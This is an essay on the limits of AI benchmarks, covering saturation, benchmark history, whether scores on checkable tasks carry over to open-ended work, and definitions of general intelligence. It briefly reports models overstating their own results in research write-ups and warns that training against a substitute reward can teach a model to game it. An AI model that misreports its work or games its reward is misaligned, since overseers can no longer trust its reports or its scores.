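*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) studied 60 benchmarks, of which 44 are in English only and 16 are multilingual. English is probably even more dominant among benchmarks in general, because the researchers searched for extra multilingual ones to fill gaps in their sample.

Branford and Kraft (2026) add in *The Benchmark Trap* that the better-known benchmarks for less widely used languages are mostly translations or adaptations of English ones. A model could do well on a translated test while knowing little about the places where people speak the language. They also cite an analysis of 20 question-answering datasets, several of which had disproportionately many questions about men and about Western locations. Training data is expensive, and a company has little incentive to buy data that won't raise its scores, so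 models can end up weak in areas the benchmarks don't cover.

In 2021, Bernard Koch, Emily Denton, Alex Hanna and Jacob Foster studied how researchers reuse datasets. They found that researchers working on the same task were concentrating on fewer and fewer datasets, and that the field relied heavily on datasets from a few elite institutions. They measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every dataset is used equally and close to 1 when one dataset gets nearly all the use. Koch discusses the study in AIhub's *The life of a dataset in machine learning research* (2022).

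That finding is now out of date. Companies today test one general-purpose model on many benchmarks, and Akhtar and colleagues found 190 different ones in 61 developers' reports from 2022 to 2025. But benchmarks with different names can test much the same thing, as many of the programming ones do.

Many of these benchmarks also no longer distinguish between the best models. Akhtar and colleagues measured this saturation by dividing the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the variation expected from chance. They converted the result, R, into an index, exp(−R²), which is 1 when the top five scores are equal and falls towards 0 as the gap grows. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 scored 0.7 or above, which they call high or very high saturation.

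The number depends on how Akhtar and colleagues counted each test's questions. Chance normally affects scores less on a test with more questions, but they treated each test as though it had only the square root of its real number of questions, so that a few enormous tests wouldn't dominate the results. Suppose the highest score on a 1,000-question test is 92% and the fifth-highest is 90%. With the adjustment, the test counts as having about 32 questions, the expected chance variation is 7.2 points, and the index is 0.93, which is very high. Without it, the variation is 1.3 points and the index is 0.09, which is low.

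Without the adjustment, the benchmarks stayed in much the same order, but only 18% remained in the same category. The ranking is therefore more reliable than the count of 29 saturated benchmarks. The index also doesn't depend on how high the scores are, so a benchmark on which the five best models all score 30% would count as saturated. Fewer than 29 may be saturated in the usual sense, with leading systems scoring near the top of the scale.

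Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) write in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years. Saturation isn't a flaw in a good test, since it may mean that the models have mastered the task. But researchers then tend to replace the benchmarks with harder tests of a similar kind, so their attention stays on the same kinds of task.

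Many benchmarks wouldn't support a claim of mastery, since most of those that Bean and colleagues reviewed had a contested definition of what they measured or none at all. Branford and Kraft report from the same review that a little under half offered neither a justification nor evidence that they measured the intended ability. A test can work before anyone has shown that it does, as the early thermometer did, so this doesn't support Branford and Kraft's conclusion that many benchmarks are largely useless. But without such evidence, someone who reads a score as a measure of "reasoning" is relying on the benchmark's name.

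### Why these tasks?

Wang and colleagues attribute the emphasis on programming to "methodological convenience". Instructions for a programming task are easy to write, and the result is easy to check. SWE-bench Verified, a checked selection from SWE-bench, automatically runs the tests that the original human programmers wrote for the same problem. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, points out that such tests run quickly and can be reused just as well on other systems.

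Automatic tests are convenient, but they can pass code that isn't ready to use. METR looked at agents' work on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects and found that the agents often wrote code that worked but couldn't be used as it was, because of gaps in the testing, poor formatting or low general quality. Automatic tests can also reject correct solutions. Akhtar and colleagues cite an OpenAI report that this was true of the tests for many of the problems models often failed on SWE-bench Verified.

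Wang and colleagues didn't test convenience against other possible explanations. Programmers build the agents, know what a good program looks like and want help with their own work. The Decoder cites an analysis by the AI company Anthropic in which software development accounted for nearly half of the actions that agents took through Anthropic's public interface, close to the 45% of benchmark matches. Benchmark designers may be testing what customers use agents for, though customers may also use agents for programming because developers have trained and tested them on it for years.

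Scoring other kinds of work is getting cheaper. Li and colleagues used an AI model to judge the answers in JobBench, which cost $1.50 to $2 for a full run. A stronger model gave almost the same scores but would have cost $38 to $46. Most of the effort now goes into deciding what the judge should look for. JobBench has 4,631 criteria, about 36 per task.

Benchmarks also have to impress people outside the field. Davis (2018), in *The Limitations of Standardized Science Tests as Benchmarks for Artificial Intelligence Research*, considered proposals to give AI systems school exams and thought their one major advantage was that the public would understand the result. But examiners leave out anything that every candidate knows. No physics exam includes questions about whether a watermelon fits in a sandwich bag, or whether folding it would help. Davis found that only 8 of the 75 questions in a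 sample physics test for American school leavers needed everyday knowledge, mostly in trivial ways.

He expected machines would need major advances in representing knowledge to pass such exams. Models trained mostly on text have since passed them, and these models also know about watermelons. Nobody could have learned that from the exam results, because the examiners never asked about watermelons.

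A benchmark designer who wants to rank models also has a reason to leave out tasks on which the models perform the same. Suppose two models are tested on ten tasks. Both succeed at four and both fail at three. Of the remaining three, one model succeeds at all three and the other succeeds at one. On all ten tasks, the scores are 70% and 50%. If the designer keeps only the three tasks that separate the models, the scores are 100% and 33%, and the ranking is much clearer.

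Akhtar and colleagues assume this purpose when they write that a benchmark's value depends on how well it distinguishes between models. That is reasonable for a company choosing a model. For someone looking for intelligence, the discarded tasks matter too, because they include tests of abilities that all current models have or that none has.

### From open argument to shared tests

AI researchers once judged one another's systems without benchmarks. In *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023), an interview-based history of language research, senior researchers recall that DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, provided "patient money" with no requirement to deliver anything. Researchers gave demonstrations, often on toy problems, and one described the measure of success as "Oh my God it does that?" Almost everyone in the field knew everyone else.

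Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, trace how this changed. In the early decades, researchers disagreed about what intelligence was and had no shared way to tell whose approach was making progress. Enthusiasm repeatedly gave way to disappointment, and funding collapsed in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s. From about 1987, DARPA and other funders steered researchers towards measurable progress on well-specified tasks, so they could judge progress by a shared test without agreeing on what intelligence was.

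The new arrangement is called the common task framework. Everyone works on the same problem with the same dataset. The organisers hold back part of the data, and a program scores each system on that part. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), DARPA had the authority and money to make this the norm. The paper lists four components of a benchmark: a problem, a dataset split in two, a metric and a public ranking. One of the best-known examples is MNIST, which tests how well a system recognises handwritten digits.

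Researchers wanted this too. Some of the language researchers recalled that benchmarks became prominent in the late 1990s and early 2000s, when their field had grown too large for people to keep track of progress through personal contacts. Shared scores let a laboratory compare its system with one built by strangers. In machine learning, *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) recounts that the graduate student David Aha had already put together a public collection of datasets in the late 1980s. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, dates the first benchmarks to the late 1950s, but they became more important after 1987.

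Shared tests did a lot to reduce observer bias. When researchers judged a demonstration by how much it surprised them, the result depended on their expectations. A program that scores output against held-out answers avoids this problem. But the tests also made the streetlight effect more likely, because the whole field now looked for intelligence in the same few tasks that were easy to score.

### Do benchmarks decide which ideas survive?

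*There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See* (Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues, 2026) argues that benchmarks also select which ideas last long enough to become useful. The paper borrows "exaptation" from biology, where it describes a feature that evolved for one purpose and later served another. Some bones of the mammalian ear, for example, were once part of the jaw. Ideas can find new uses too. Engineers developed graphics chips to draw video games and other images, and the chips later made it practical to train large neural networks.

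An idea can find a second use only if someone keeps working on it in the meantime, and Lotfi and colleagues think benchmarks make this harder. Suppose an established method scores 90% after ten years of tuning, and a new one scores 85% in its first year but would reach 95% after five more. The new method ranks lower this year. Besides coming up with the idea, its inventors have to redo years of engineering before anyone will take the comparison seriously.

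The main example is neural networks. Support vector machines are programs that sort examples into two groups by finding the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, they did better than neural networks on the benchmarks of the day, and researchers turned away from neural networks, which later became the basis of modern AI.

This history also supports the opposite conclusion. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) also attributes the neglect to two other beliefs among researchers, that neural networks needed impractical amounts of computing and that they were theoretically inelegant. The first was largely true until graphics chips solved the problem. The second was a matter of taste, and a benchmark helped to overcome it. In 2012, a neural network called AlexNet had a breakthrough result on ImageNet, a benchmark for recognising what is in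 a photograph. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), the machine learning researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson recalls a lot of stigma around such methods. He thinks researchers might have taken many more years to accept them without benchmarks like ImageNet.

Neural networks had also fallen out of favour before benchmarks became dominant. According to Brooks, symbolic search crowded them out of AI for much of the period from 1956 to 1987, although Lotfi and colleagues describe those years as a time when rival approaches could coexist. Fashion and personal influence can also lead a field to abandon ideas, and the researchers who still support those ideas then have no agreed way to show that everyone else is wrong.

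Machine translation supports Lotfi and colleagues' argument better. Researchers tried neural translation as early as 1997, but the field kept using statistical methods, which use large collections of translated text to learn which phrases correspond. Neural systems became competitive in about 2014. Lotfi and colleagues accept that benchmark results eventually showed the value of neural systems, and claim only that benchmarks delayed the change. That seems likely, but nobody can say how much of the 17-year delay was due to benchmarks rather than slow computers and a shortage of data.

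Their third example hardly supports their argument. A 2014 paper introduced generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network produces images and another is trained to tell them from real ones. The paper didn't claim that its images were better than those of existing methods, and one reviewer thought it might not be strong enough for the conference. The conference accepted it anyway, so in this case at least, the reviewers didn't insist on a score that beat existing methods. The paper became one of the most cited in machine learning.

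All of these ideas survived, so they can't show whether benchmarks have permanently destroyed other good ideas that nobody has heard of. Koch and Peterson point to methods that faded after neural networks took over in about 2014, including support vector machines and Bayesian networks, which represent a problem as a web of probabilities. According to *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), they partly blame narrow benchmarks that suit methods whose scores improve with scale. But the methods would also have faded if neural networks were simply better.

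Lotfi and colleagues also cite larger studies, though these don't isolate the effect of benchmarks. One, covering 65 million papers and patents, found that small teams more often started new lines of work while large teams developed existing ones. Another, of 41 million papers, found that AI tools narrow the range of topics scientists pursue. This second study is about scientists who use AI in their work, so it provides little evidence of how AI researchers judge one another.

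The statistician David Donoho has made the best-known case for shared tasks. According to Lotfi and colleagues, he attributes faster progress to "frictionless reproducibility", the combination of shared data, shared code and open competition. A researcher can download everything behind the best result, change one part and see the same day whether it helped. The computer scientist Benjamin Recht replied that this turns machine learning into a huge search in which researchers fixate on goals where small improvements are possible and ignore the rest.

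Donoho and Recht can both be right. Shared tasks can help researchers make much faster progress on whatever the tasks measure, but they don't show whether researchers should measure something else. The history of neural networks supports Donoho on speed, and the distribution of tasks that Wang and colleagues found is what Recht would expect.

Lotfi and colleagues think the problem is getting worse because researchers now want systems to be safe and understandable as well as intelligent. They argue that intelligent behaviour has a ground truth that doesn't depend on the evaluator, whereas people have to decide together what counts as safe. They overstate the contrast, since researchers have no agreed criterion for general intelligence either, but it holds for many individual tasks. A program can check a proof, for example, but not whether an AI system would remain trustworthy in circumstances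 nobody has thought of. Researchers who work only on tasks that a program can score will tend to neglect that question.

### Who benefits from the scores?

Branford and Kraft make the more serious accusation that benchmarks entrench the power of rich companies and mislead the public. They argue that benchmarking involves four of the five "faces" of oppression described by the political philosopher Iris Marion Young. Many researchers work to raise scores that mainly benefit large companies (exploitation). Those who can't afford the computing, or who work on neglected languages, end up at the edge of the field (marginalisation). Others take part but have no say in the rules (powerlessness), and everyone has to accept one group's standards as neutral (cultural imperialism). Branford and Kraft think this can result from many people making reasonable choices, without bad intentions.

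The evidence that benchmarks can mislead the public is fairly good. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, said that the results for the company's Llama 4 models "were fudged a little bit", and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. Anyone who assumed that all the scores came from a single model would have overrated it.

Their other main case is FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems that the research organisation Epoch AI commissioned from experts. OpenAI paid for it, but neither organisation disclosed this until December 2024, when OpenAI announced its o3 model and advertised its FrontierMath score. OpenAI had agreed not to train on the problems, but only verbally. Readers should have known about this conflict of interest. But Branford and Kraft offer no evidence that OpenAI broke the agreement, and they exaggerate when they write that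 the deal "invalidates the very idea of AI evaluation". AI systems have since solved open problems in mathematics, whose answers could not have leaked from a benchmark, so anyone who took the score as a sign of growing mathematical ability was right about the trend.

They also overstate the general case when they say that many prominent benchmarks do nothing but mislead the public and exclude outsiders. Companies do have a financial interest in making their models sound human, which is a good reason to check their claims but isn't evidence that they are false.

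The charge about power has less evidence. Cutting-edge AI research needs expensive computers, which would favour rich companies however people judged the results. Benchmarks add to this advantage when a company can afford to tune its models to the test. Lotfi and colleagues cite the most direct evidence of unfairness in either paper, which is research on one leaderboard where a handful of companies benefited from private testing that other competitors didn't know about.

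Public tests can also help outsiders. AlexNet's makers used one to persuade sceptical researchers, and university researchers led the work on JobBench, which gives outsiders a way to check companies' claims about their agents. To show that benchmarks themselves concentrate power, researchers would need to compare parts of AI research that rely heavily on them with parts that don't, while allowing for the cost of computing. Branford and Kraft don't make this comparison, and they concede that the field has no better alternative to benchmarks yet.

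## Does progress on easily scored tasks carry over to the rest?

If abilities rise and fall together, researchers can learn a good deal about the others by testing a few. This is the strongest reply to the charge that AI researchers are searching under a streetlight. If a model that does well at programming nearly always does well at everything else, it hardly matters that so many tests are about programming.

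### The general factor

In 1904, the English psychologist Charles Spearman compared schoolchildren's marks in subjects such as classics, French and mathematics, along with their ability to tell musical notes apart. Children who did well in one tended to do well in the others, and Spearman proposed that a single general factor, which he called g, contributed to all of them. Psychologists have found the same pattern many times since. Across a broad range of mental tests, one factor typically accounts for 40% to 50% of the variance in people's scores.

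The pattern doesn't prove that people have one underlying ability. Godfrey Thomson pointed out in 1916 that many small abilities could produce it. Suppose the mind has 100 independent abilities, and each test draws on 50 of them at random. Any two tests will share about 25, so their scores will have a correlation of about 0.5 (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one), even though there is no general ability. The difference between Spearman's account and Thomson's doesn't matter for predicting one score from another, but it does matter when people practice for a test, because on Thomson's account practice strengthens only the small abilities that the test draws on.

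AI models' scores on different tests correlate even more strongly than people's do. In 2023, David Ilić analysed two public leaderboards, the larger covering 1,232 language models, and found that one factor accounted for 85% of the variance. Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto (2024) studied about a hundred models and found that one component accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in benchmark scores, and three for about 97%. Ryan Burnell and colleagues looked at 29 models and 27 tasks, and thought three factors described the results better than one. They called these reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling.

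Epoch AI builds the pattern into its capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into a single number. The index gives each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a steepness a. It predicts that the model will score 1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D))), which is 50% when capability equals difficulty, and Epoch chooses the values that best fit the real scores. This lets Epoch compare models that have never been tested on the same benchmark. But the formula assumes a single scale. When Epoch's Greg Burnham looked in 2025 for differences between models that this scale did not capture, he found a second dimension on which Anthropic's Claude models stood out. They were better at working as agents, and worse at mathematics and vision, than their general level suggested.

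Some of this correlation between tests comes from comparing models of very different ability. Among children aged five to fifteen, shoe size predicts vocabulary, because older children have bigger feet and know more words. Suppose a model's score on each of two tests is its general level plus a part specific to that test, which has a variance of 1. If the sample includes both old and new models, their general levels might have a variance of 9, and the correlation between the tests is then 0.9 (9 ÷ 10). Among this year's leading models, the variance in general level might be only 1, which makes the correlation 0.5 (1 ÷ 2). The large studies are therefore better evidence about the difference between a 2022 model and a 2026 one than about which of two 2026 models to trust with an untested job.

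### What a correlation of 0.8 would buy

Suppose the correlation between tested and untested tasks is 0.8, and a model is two standard deviations above average on the tested ones, ahead of about 98% of models. We would expect it to be 1.6 standard deviations above average on the untested ones (0.8 × 2). Among models with the same tested score, untested scores would have a standard deviation of 0.6 (√(1 − 0.8²)), so about 95% of these models would be between 0.4 and 2.8 standard deviations above average on the untested tasks.

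Nearly all of these models are above average on the untested tasks, so a customer who chose by test scores would seldom choose badly. But a model at 0.4 is barely better than average and one at 2.8 is exceptional, and the customer couldn't tell them apart by their test scores. With a correlation of 0.5, the best guess falls to 1.0, the spread grows to 0.87, and about one such model in eight is below average on the untested tasks.

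Researchers can't measure this correlation for tasks they can't score. The studies above all used tasks with a scoring rule, so they show a correlation only among tasks that can be scored. They give some reason to expect it to extend to other tasks, since even scorable tasks such as programming and reading comprehension aren't obviously alike, but they can't show that it does.

### Training on answers that a program can check

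The link might also weaken because much of the recent progress in mathematics and programming comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A model attempts a problem several times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The version that the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 models compares each attempt with the average of its group, so the model learns nothing from a problem if every attempt is wrong. If no program can tell a right answer from a wrong one, developers need a substitute, such as a second model that predicts what people will like. The model in training may then learn to score well on the substitute instead of doing better work.

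DeepSeek reported in January 2025 that the method had raised one model's score on a difficult mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71.0%. But the model's writing was hard to read and often mixed languages. The training rewarded correct answers and use of a required format, but did not reward readability.

Training of this kind can make an old correlation between tested and untested tasks misleading. Suppose a model is one standard deviation above average on tested tasks and, as the correlation predicts, about 0.8 above average on untested ones. Its developers then train it on the tested tasks until it gains another standard deviation there, but only a fifth of that gain carries over. The model is now about 1.0 above average on untested tasks (0.8 + 0.2), while the old correlation would predict 1.6.

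In 2025, Maggie Huan and colleagues tested more than 20 open models that developers had trained to reason, and found that most of the models that had become good at mathematics had not improved much in other areas. They then trained one model on mathematics alone, using two methods. Reinforcement learning produced gains that carried over well to other subjects, while imitating worked solutions often made the model lose abilities it already had. This gives the carry-over view some support, because reinforcement learning is the method that depends on checkable answers. However, the other subjects also had scoring rules, so the study did not test whether gains carry over to tasks without them.

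### Longer tasks and fuzzier ones

METR's best-known measure of AI progress is the 50% time horizon, which is how long people typically take on tasks that a model completes half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and reported that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months, which means the horizon grows tenfold each year instead of roughly threefold. Public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks with checkable answers. On coding and optimisation, they usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

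The time a task takes people is an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) recomputed the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes were nearly equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes the earlier growth somewhat less impressive, but it can't explain the recent growth, because the best models had already passed 30 minutes by the spring of 2025.

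Kinniment and colleagues also found that models improved on tasks that are hard to score, which is the more important result for carry-over. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers judged them. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, the best models went from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" in a year. The same article reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, which implies that the bar was not very high. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The improvement is evidence of carry-over, but verbal grades are more exposed to observer bias than counts of tests passed.

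If AI is speeding up a company's research as a whole, either it is helping with more than the parts a program can check, or those parts were holding the research back. METR investigated this at Anthropic in October 2026. According to the writer Zvi Mowshowitz's summary of the findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI probably accounts for most of the acceleration.

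That estimate relies partly on Epoch's capabilities index, which is built from benchmark scores. A company that was getting faster only at what benchmarks measure would look much the same on that index. Outsiders can't easily check the rest of the evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

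### Research taste

Researchers often use the word "taste" for the ability to tell which ideas are worth pursuing. An idea's worth may not be clear for years, so a test of taste often has to rely on people's opinions.

For TASTE, which Anthropic published in August 2026, Baig, Joren and Benton asked experienced safety researchers to rate AI-written proposals for safety research. The raters' first judgements matched those of other researchers only 53% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Agreement improved after the raters discussed their scores and the team kept only confident judgements. The finished benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals, and the team estimates that a human researcher would agree with its verdicts 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the verdicts 60% of the time at its highest reasoning effort and 48% at low effort.

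With only 92 pairs, a score of 60% has a standard error of about 5 points, so the best model may have done little better than random guessing. The gap between its score and the 77% estimated for people is harder to attribute to chance.

TASTE relies on the opinions of researchers who mostly disagreed before they talked to one another, and has no results to check them against. It may have found a kind of judgement that models lack, or a set of preferences, common among safety researchers, that has little to do with which proposals would work. Running some of the proposals would help show which it found, although the outcomes of safety research can also be hard to judge.

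### Whole research projects

Judging proposals is only part of research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports the first results from InnovationEval, which tests whether a model can invent a training method as good as a recently published human one that it has never seen. The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, lets a model teach itself from its own mistakes. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models did better but still didn't fully solve the task, and they had already seen the human method.

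This comparison is hard on the models because the human method worked well enough to publish, and nobody counted the human attempts that failed. If only one human project in twenty produces something as good, 19 out of 20 human teams would also fail InnovationEval. The models' exaggerated write-ups are more worrying, because a human team that has failed can usually say so, while a reader who relied on the models' reports would have been misled about results that take a lot of work to check.

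In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) used a different design, called a shadow evaluation. They gave an agent the central question of a good unpublished paper and had the paper's authors grade its work. Kirgis and colleagues objected to the usual alternative, sending AI-written papers to a conference for blind review, because reviewers are overworked and their verdicts are partly random. The agents completed all the engineering on both questions they were given, but the papers' authors rejected both results.

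Researchers who have spent months on a question are among the people best placed to spot a shallow answer to it. But these graders had a favourite answer, they knew that a machine had written the papers, and they graded only two. A stronger test would mix in attempts by human researchers from outside the project and hide from the graders who wrote each one. Even so, only a large fault in the grading could turn two acceptable papers into two clear rejections.

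### Work that someone has to accept

The same piece of code can be scored by automatic tests and by human review. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the automatic tests on 38% of METR's 18 real programming tasks, but none of its code was ready to use. In March 2026, METR published a larger comparison in which maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed AI-written code that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. They would have rejected about half of it, even after METR adjusted for maintainers also rejecting some code written by people.

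Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026), an issue of a newsletter by the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, calls SWE-bench a reliable proxy for coding ability, and reports that Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9%. The review doesn't contradict him if he means that better scores go with better programmers. It does contradict anyone who reads 93.9% as the share of problems the model can take off someone's hands. If maintainers still turned down half of the code that passed, the usable share would be about 47%. (They may turn down less now, since the code METR used came from models of 2024 and 2025.)

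AI models have scored lower on paid work outside programming. The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, consists of 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, in fields such as design, architecture and video. When it appeared in October 2025, the best agent produced work as good as the freelancer's on 2.5% of them. Today's leading models are all newer, so the figure is useful mainly as a starting point. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six current models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do in their jobs. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two at the top of Epoch's capabilities index.

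Hong's result shows how a general factor can be real and still mislead. The two models may well have been the best of the six at Epoch's work, as their position on the index would suggest. But the index only ranks models against each other, so a high position doesn't mean a model is good enough to employ.

OpenAI has the most detailed figures on work inside an AI company. In September, its *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an automated research "intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still decided which ideas to pursue. In November, OpenAI put the agents' success rate at 46% for delegated research tasks that take people two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Both claims can be true, but most readers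 of the September announcement would have expected a higher success rate on tasks that short.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) compares figures like these with forecasts based on benchmarks, using an 80% success rate instead of 50%. He uses models' positions on Epoch's index to estimate the time horizons METR would find for them. These estimates are 33 times as long as the horizons for the same models on OpenAI's internal work, and 41 times as long as those on Google's. He also makes a comparison with a larger gap, between a benchmark horizon of 26.7 hours and one at OpenAI that works out at about 12 minutes (26.7 hours ÷ 133). The 26.7 hours is for the most capable model anywhere, so the 33-fold gap is the fairer comparison.

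Using an 80% success threshold also makes the gap look larger. If agents complete 46% of tasks lasting two to four hours, they probably complete half of tasks lasting around two hours. METR's best public figure at 50% is 27 hours, which makes the gap roughly tenfold. Real assignments include some that are impossible or badly explained, and these count as failures for any worker. If a tenth of the tasks are impossible, an agent needs to complete 89% of the others to reach 80% overall (0.8 ÷ 0.9). If a fifth are impossible, it needs to complete all the others.

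Naam attributes the remaining gap to tasks that a machine can mark as passed or failed being more clear-cut than real work, which is a form of the streetlight effect. Even within computing, where AI is strongest, selecting such tasks seems to make a difference of about a factor of ten.

### A chasm or a delay?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, who study AI's effects on society, write in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) that there is "a growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but they think most tests of this measure only the verifiable part. Kapoor and Narayanan's main evidence is the pair of papers that the original authors rejected. This is evidence of a gap, but showing that the gap is growing takes at least two measurements. They plan to repeat the evaluation regularly.

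The rival view is that AI will improve at open-ended work as it did at programming, only later. *Taste Is the Next Capability AI Will Crack*, a blog post, supports this with figures from real research sessions at Anthropic. Judges rated the next step proposed by Claude Opus 4.7 better than the human researcher's in 50% of cases, and a Mythos model raised this to 60%. Choosing a next step is a much smaller decision than choosing a research programme, and the judges compared proposals rather than results. Still, the trend is in the direction we would expect if progress on open-ended work were only delayed.

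The two views differ on whether the ratio between the time horizons stays constant. Suppose open-ended work follows checkable work with a fixed delay, and both horizons double every 3.6 months. A tenfold gap then corresponds to a delay of 12 months, a 33-fold gap to 18 months, and neither ratio changes. But if the horizon for open-ended work doubles only every 7.2 months, a tenfold gap becomes about 32-fold after a year. The difference in hours grows in both cases, so a plot of the hours will show a widening gap even if there is only a delay.

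Naam reports that the ratio grew between June and October 2026, because the horizon at OpenAI rose much more slowly than forecasts based on benchmarks. This is the best evidence for a growing gap, but it covers only four months, and OpenAI says its researchers were giving agents increasingly complex tasks during that time. If people delegate harder work as agents improve, the success rate on delegated work will understate the improvement.

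METR's results on designing evaluations are more consistent with a delay. TASTE, like the two rejected papers, shows a gap at one moment and can't show whether it is growing or shrinking. This leaves strong evidence that a gap exists but only weak evidence about how it is changing. According to Newsroom America, METR researcher Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. If so, the disagreement would continue for some time.

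Open-ended work could still be within AI's reach even if the gap grew. In the example with the slower doubling time, the horizon for open-ended work still triples every year. So people who disagree about the ratio may agree that AI will eventually do most of this work, and differ by a few years about when.

### What the theorems show

AI systems have settled major open problems in areas of mathematics where a program can check the proofs. This is strong evidence that training on checkable answers produces more than skill at tests. Nobody knew the answers to these problems beforehand, and the program checks only the finished proof. It doesn't score the decision to try one lemma before another, to borrow a construction from a different field or to abandon an approach after a week. Those decisions resemble the judgement people call taste, and models acquired enough of it to solve problems that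 mathematicians had failed to solve.

But people had already chosen these questions and stated them precisely, and a check would have caught a wrong answer. Mathematicians disagree about which questions are worth asking, and no program can settle that for them. The theorems are therefore evidence that progress carries over to the unscored steps toward a checkable result, but much weaker evidence that it carries over to work whose result can't be checked.

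## How do definitions of general AI depend on the people who write them?

Whoever defines general intelligence has to decide how much proving theorems counts towards it, just as they do for cooking a meal or learning Turkish. How close the new theorems bring AI to general intelligence depends on that decision. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, sort existing definitions by whether a system must already be able to do the tasks or only to learn them, and by whether the tasks that matter are all possible tasks, the ones people can do, or only the ones people consider important.

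### A formula with no people in it

Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter wanted a definition that would apply to any kind of mind. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turned this into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent's rule for choosing what to do next. μ is an environment, such as a maze, a market or a game of chess, and the sum covers every environment a computer program could produce. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected reward in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment, and 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. A 10-bit environment has a weight of about a thousandth and a 20-bit one about a millionth, so simple environments count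 most.

Legg and Hutter justified giving simpler environments more weight by Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports their focus on decisions across many environments but rejects this justification. The razor is advice about what to believe, so even if simple hypotheses are more often true, it doesn't follow that success in simple environments is a larger part of intelligence.

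The weights can determine which of two systems is more intelligent. Suppose there are only three environments. System A scores 0.9, 0.2 and 0.5 in them, and system B scores 0.5, 0.8 and 0.5.

| Weights of the three environments | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| One third each | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.68 |

A is ahead of B whenever the first environment has more than one and a half times the weight of the second. In Legg and Hutter's formula, each extra bit in an environment's program halves its weight. B therefore wins if the two programs are equally long, but A wins if the first environment's program is one bit shorter.

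### Which computer?

The length of a program depends on the language. In a language with a built-in command for chess, a program that produces a game of chess is very short. To calculate K, someone therefore has to choose a reference machine, an idealised computer that runs all the programs. Mathematicians can often ignore this choice, because translating programs from one machine to another adds at most a fixed number of bits. But in this formula the number of bits is in the exponent, so ten extra bits divide an environment's weight by about a thousand.

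Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, worked out how much a bad choice of weights could distort an agent's score. They imagined an environment in which the agent's first action leads either to "heaven", a reward of 1 forever, or to "hell", a reward of 0 forever. They gave this environment 99.9% of the weight, which has about the same effect as making every other program ten bits longer. An agent that happens to choose the right first action scores above 0.999, and one that chooses wrongly scores below 0.001, whatever else either can do.

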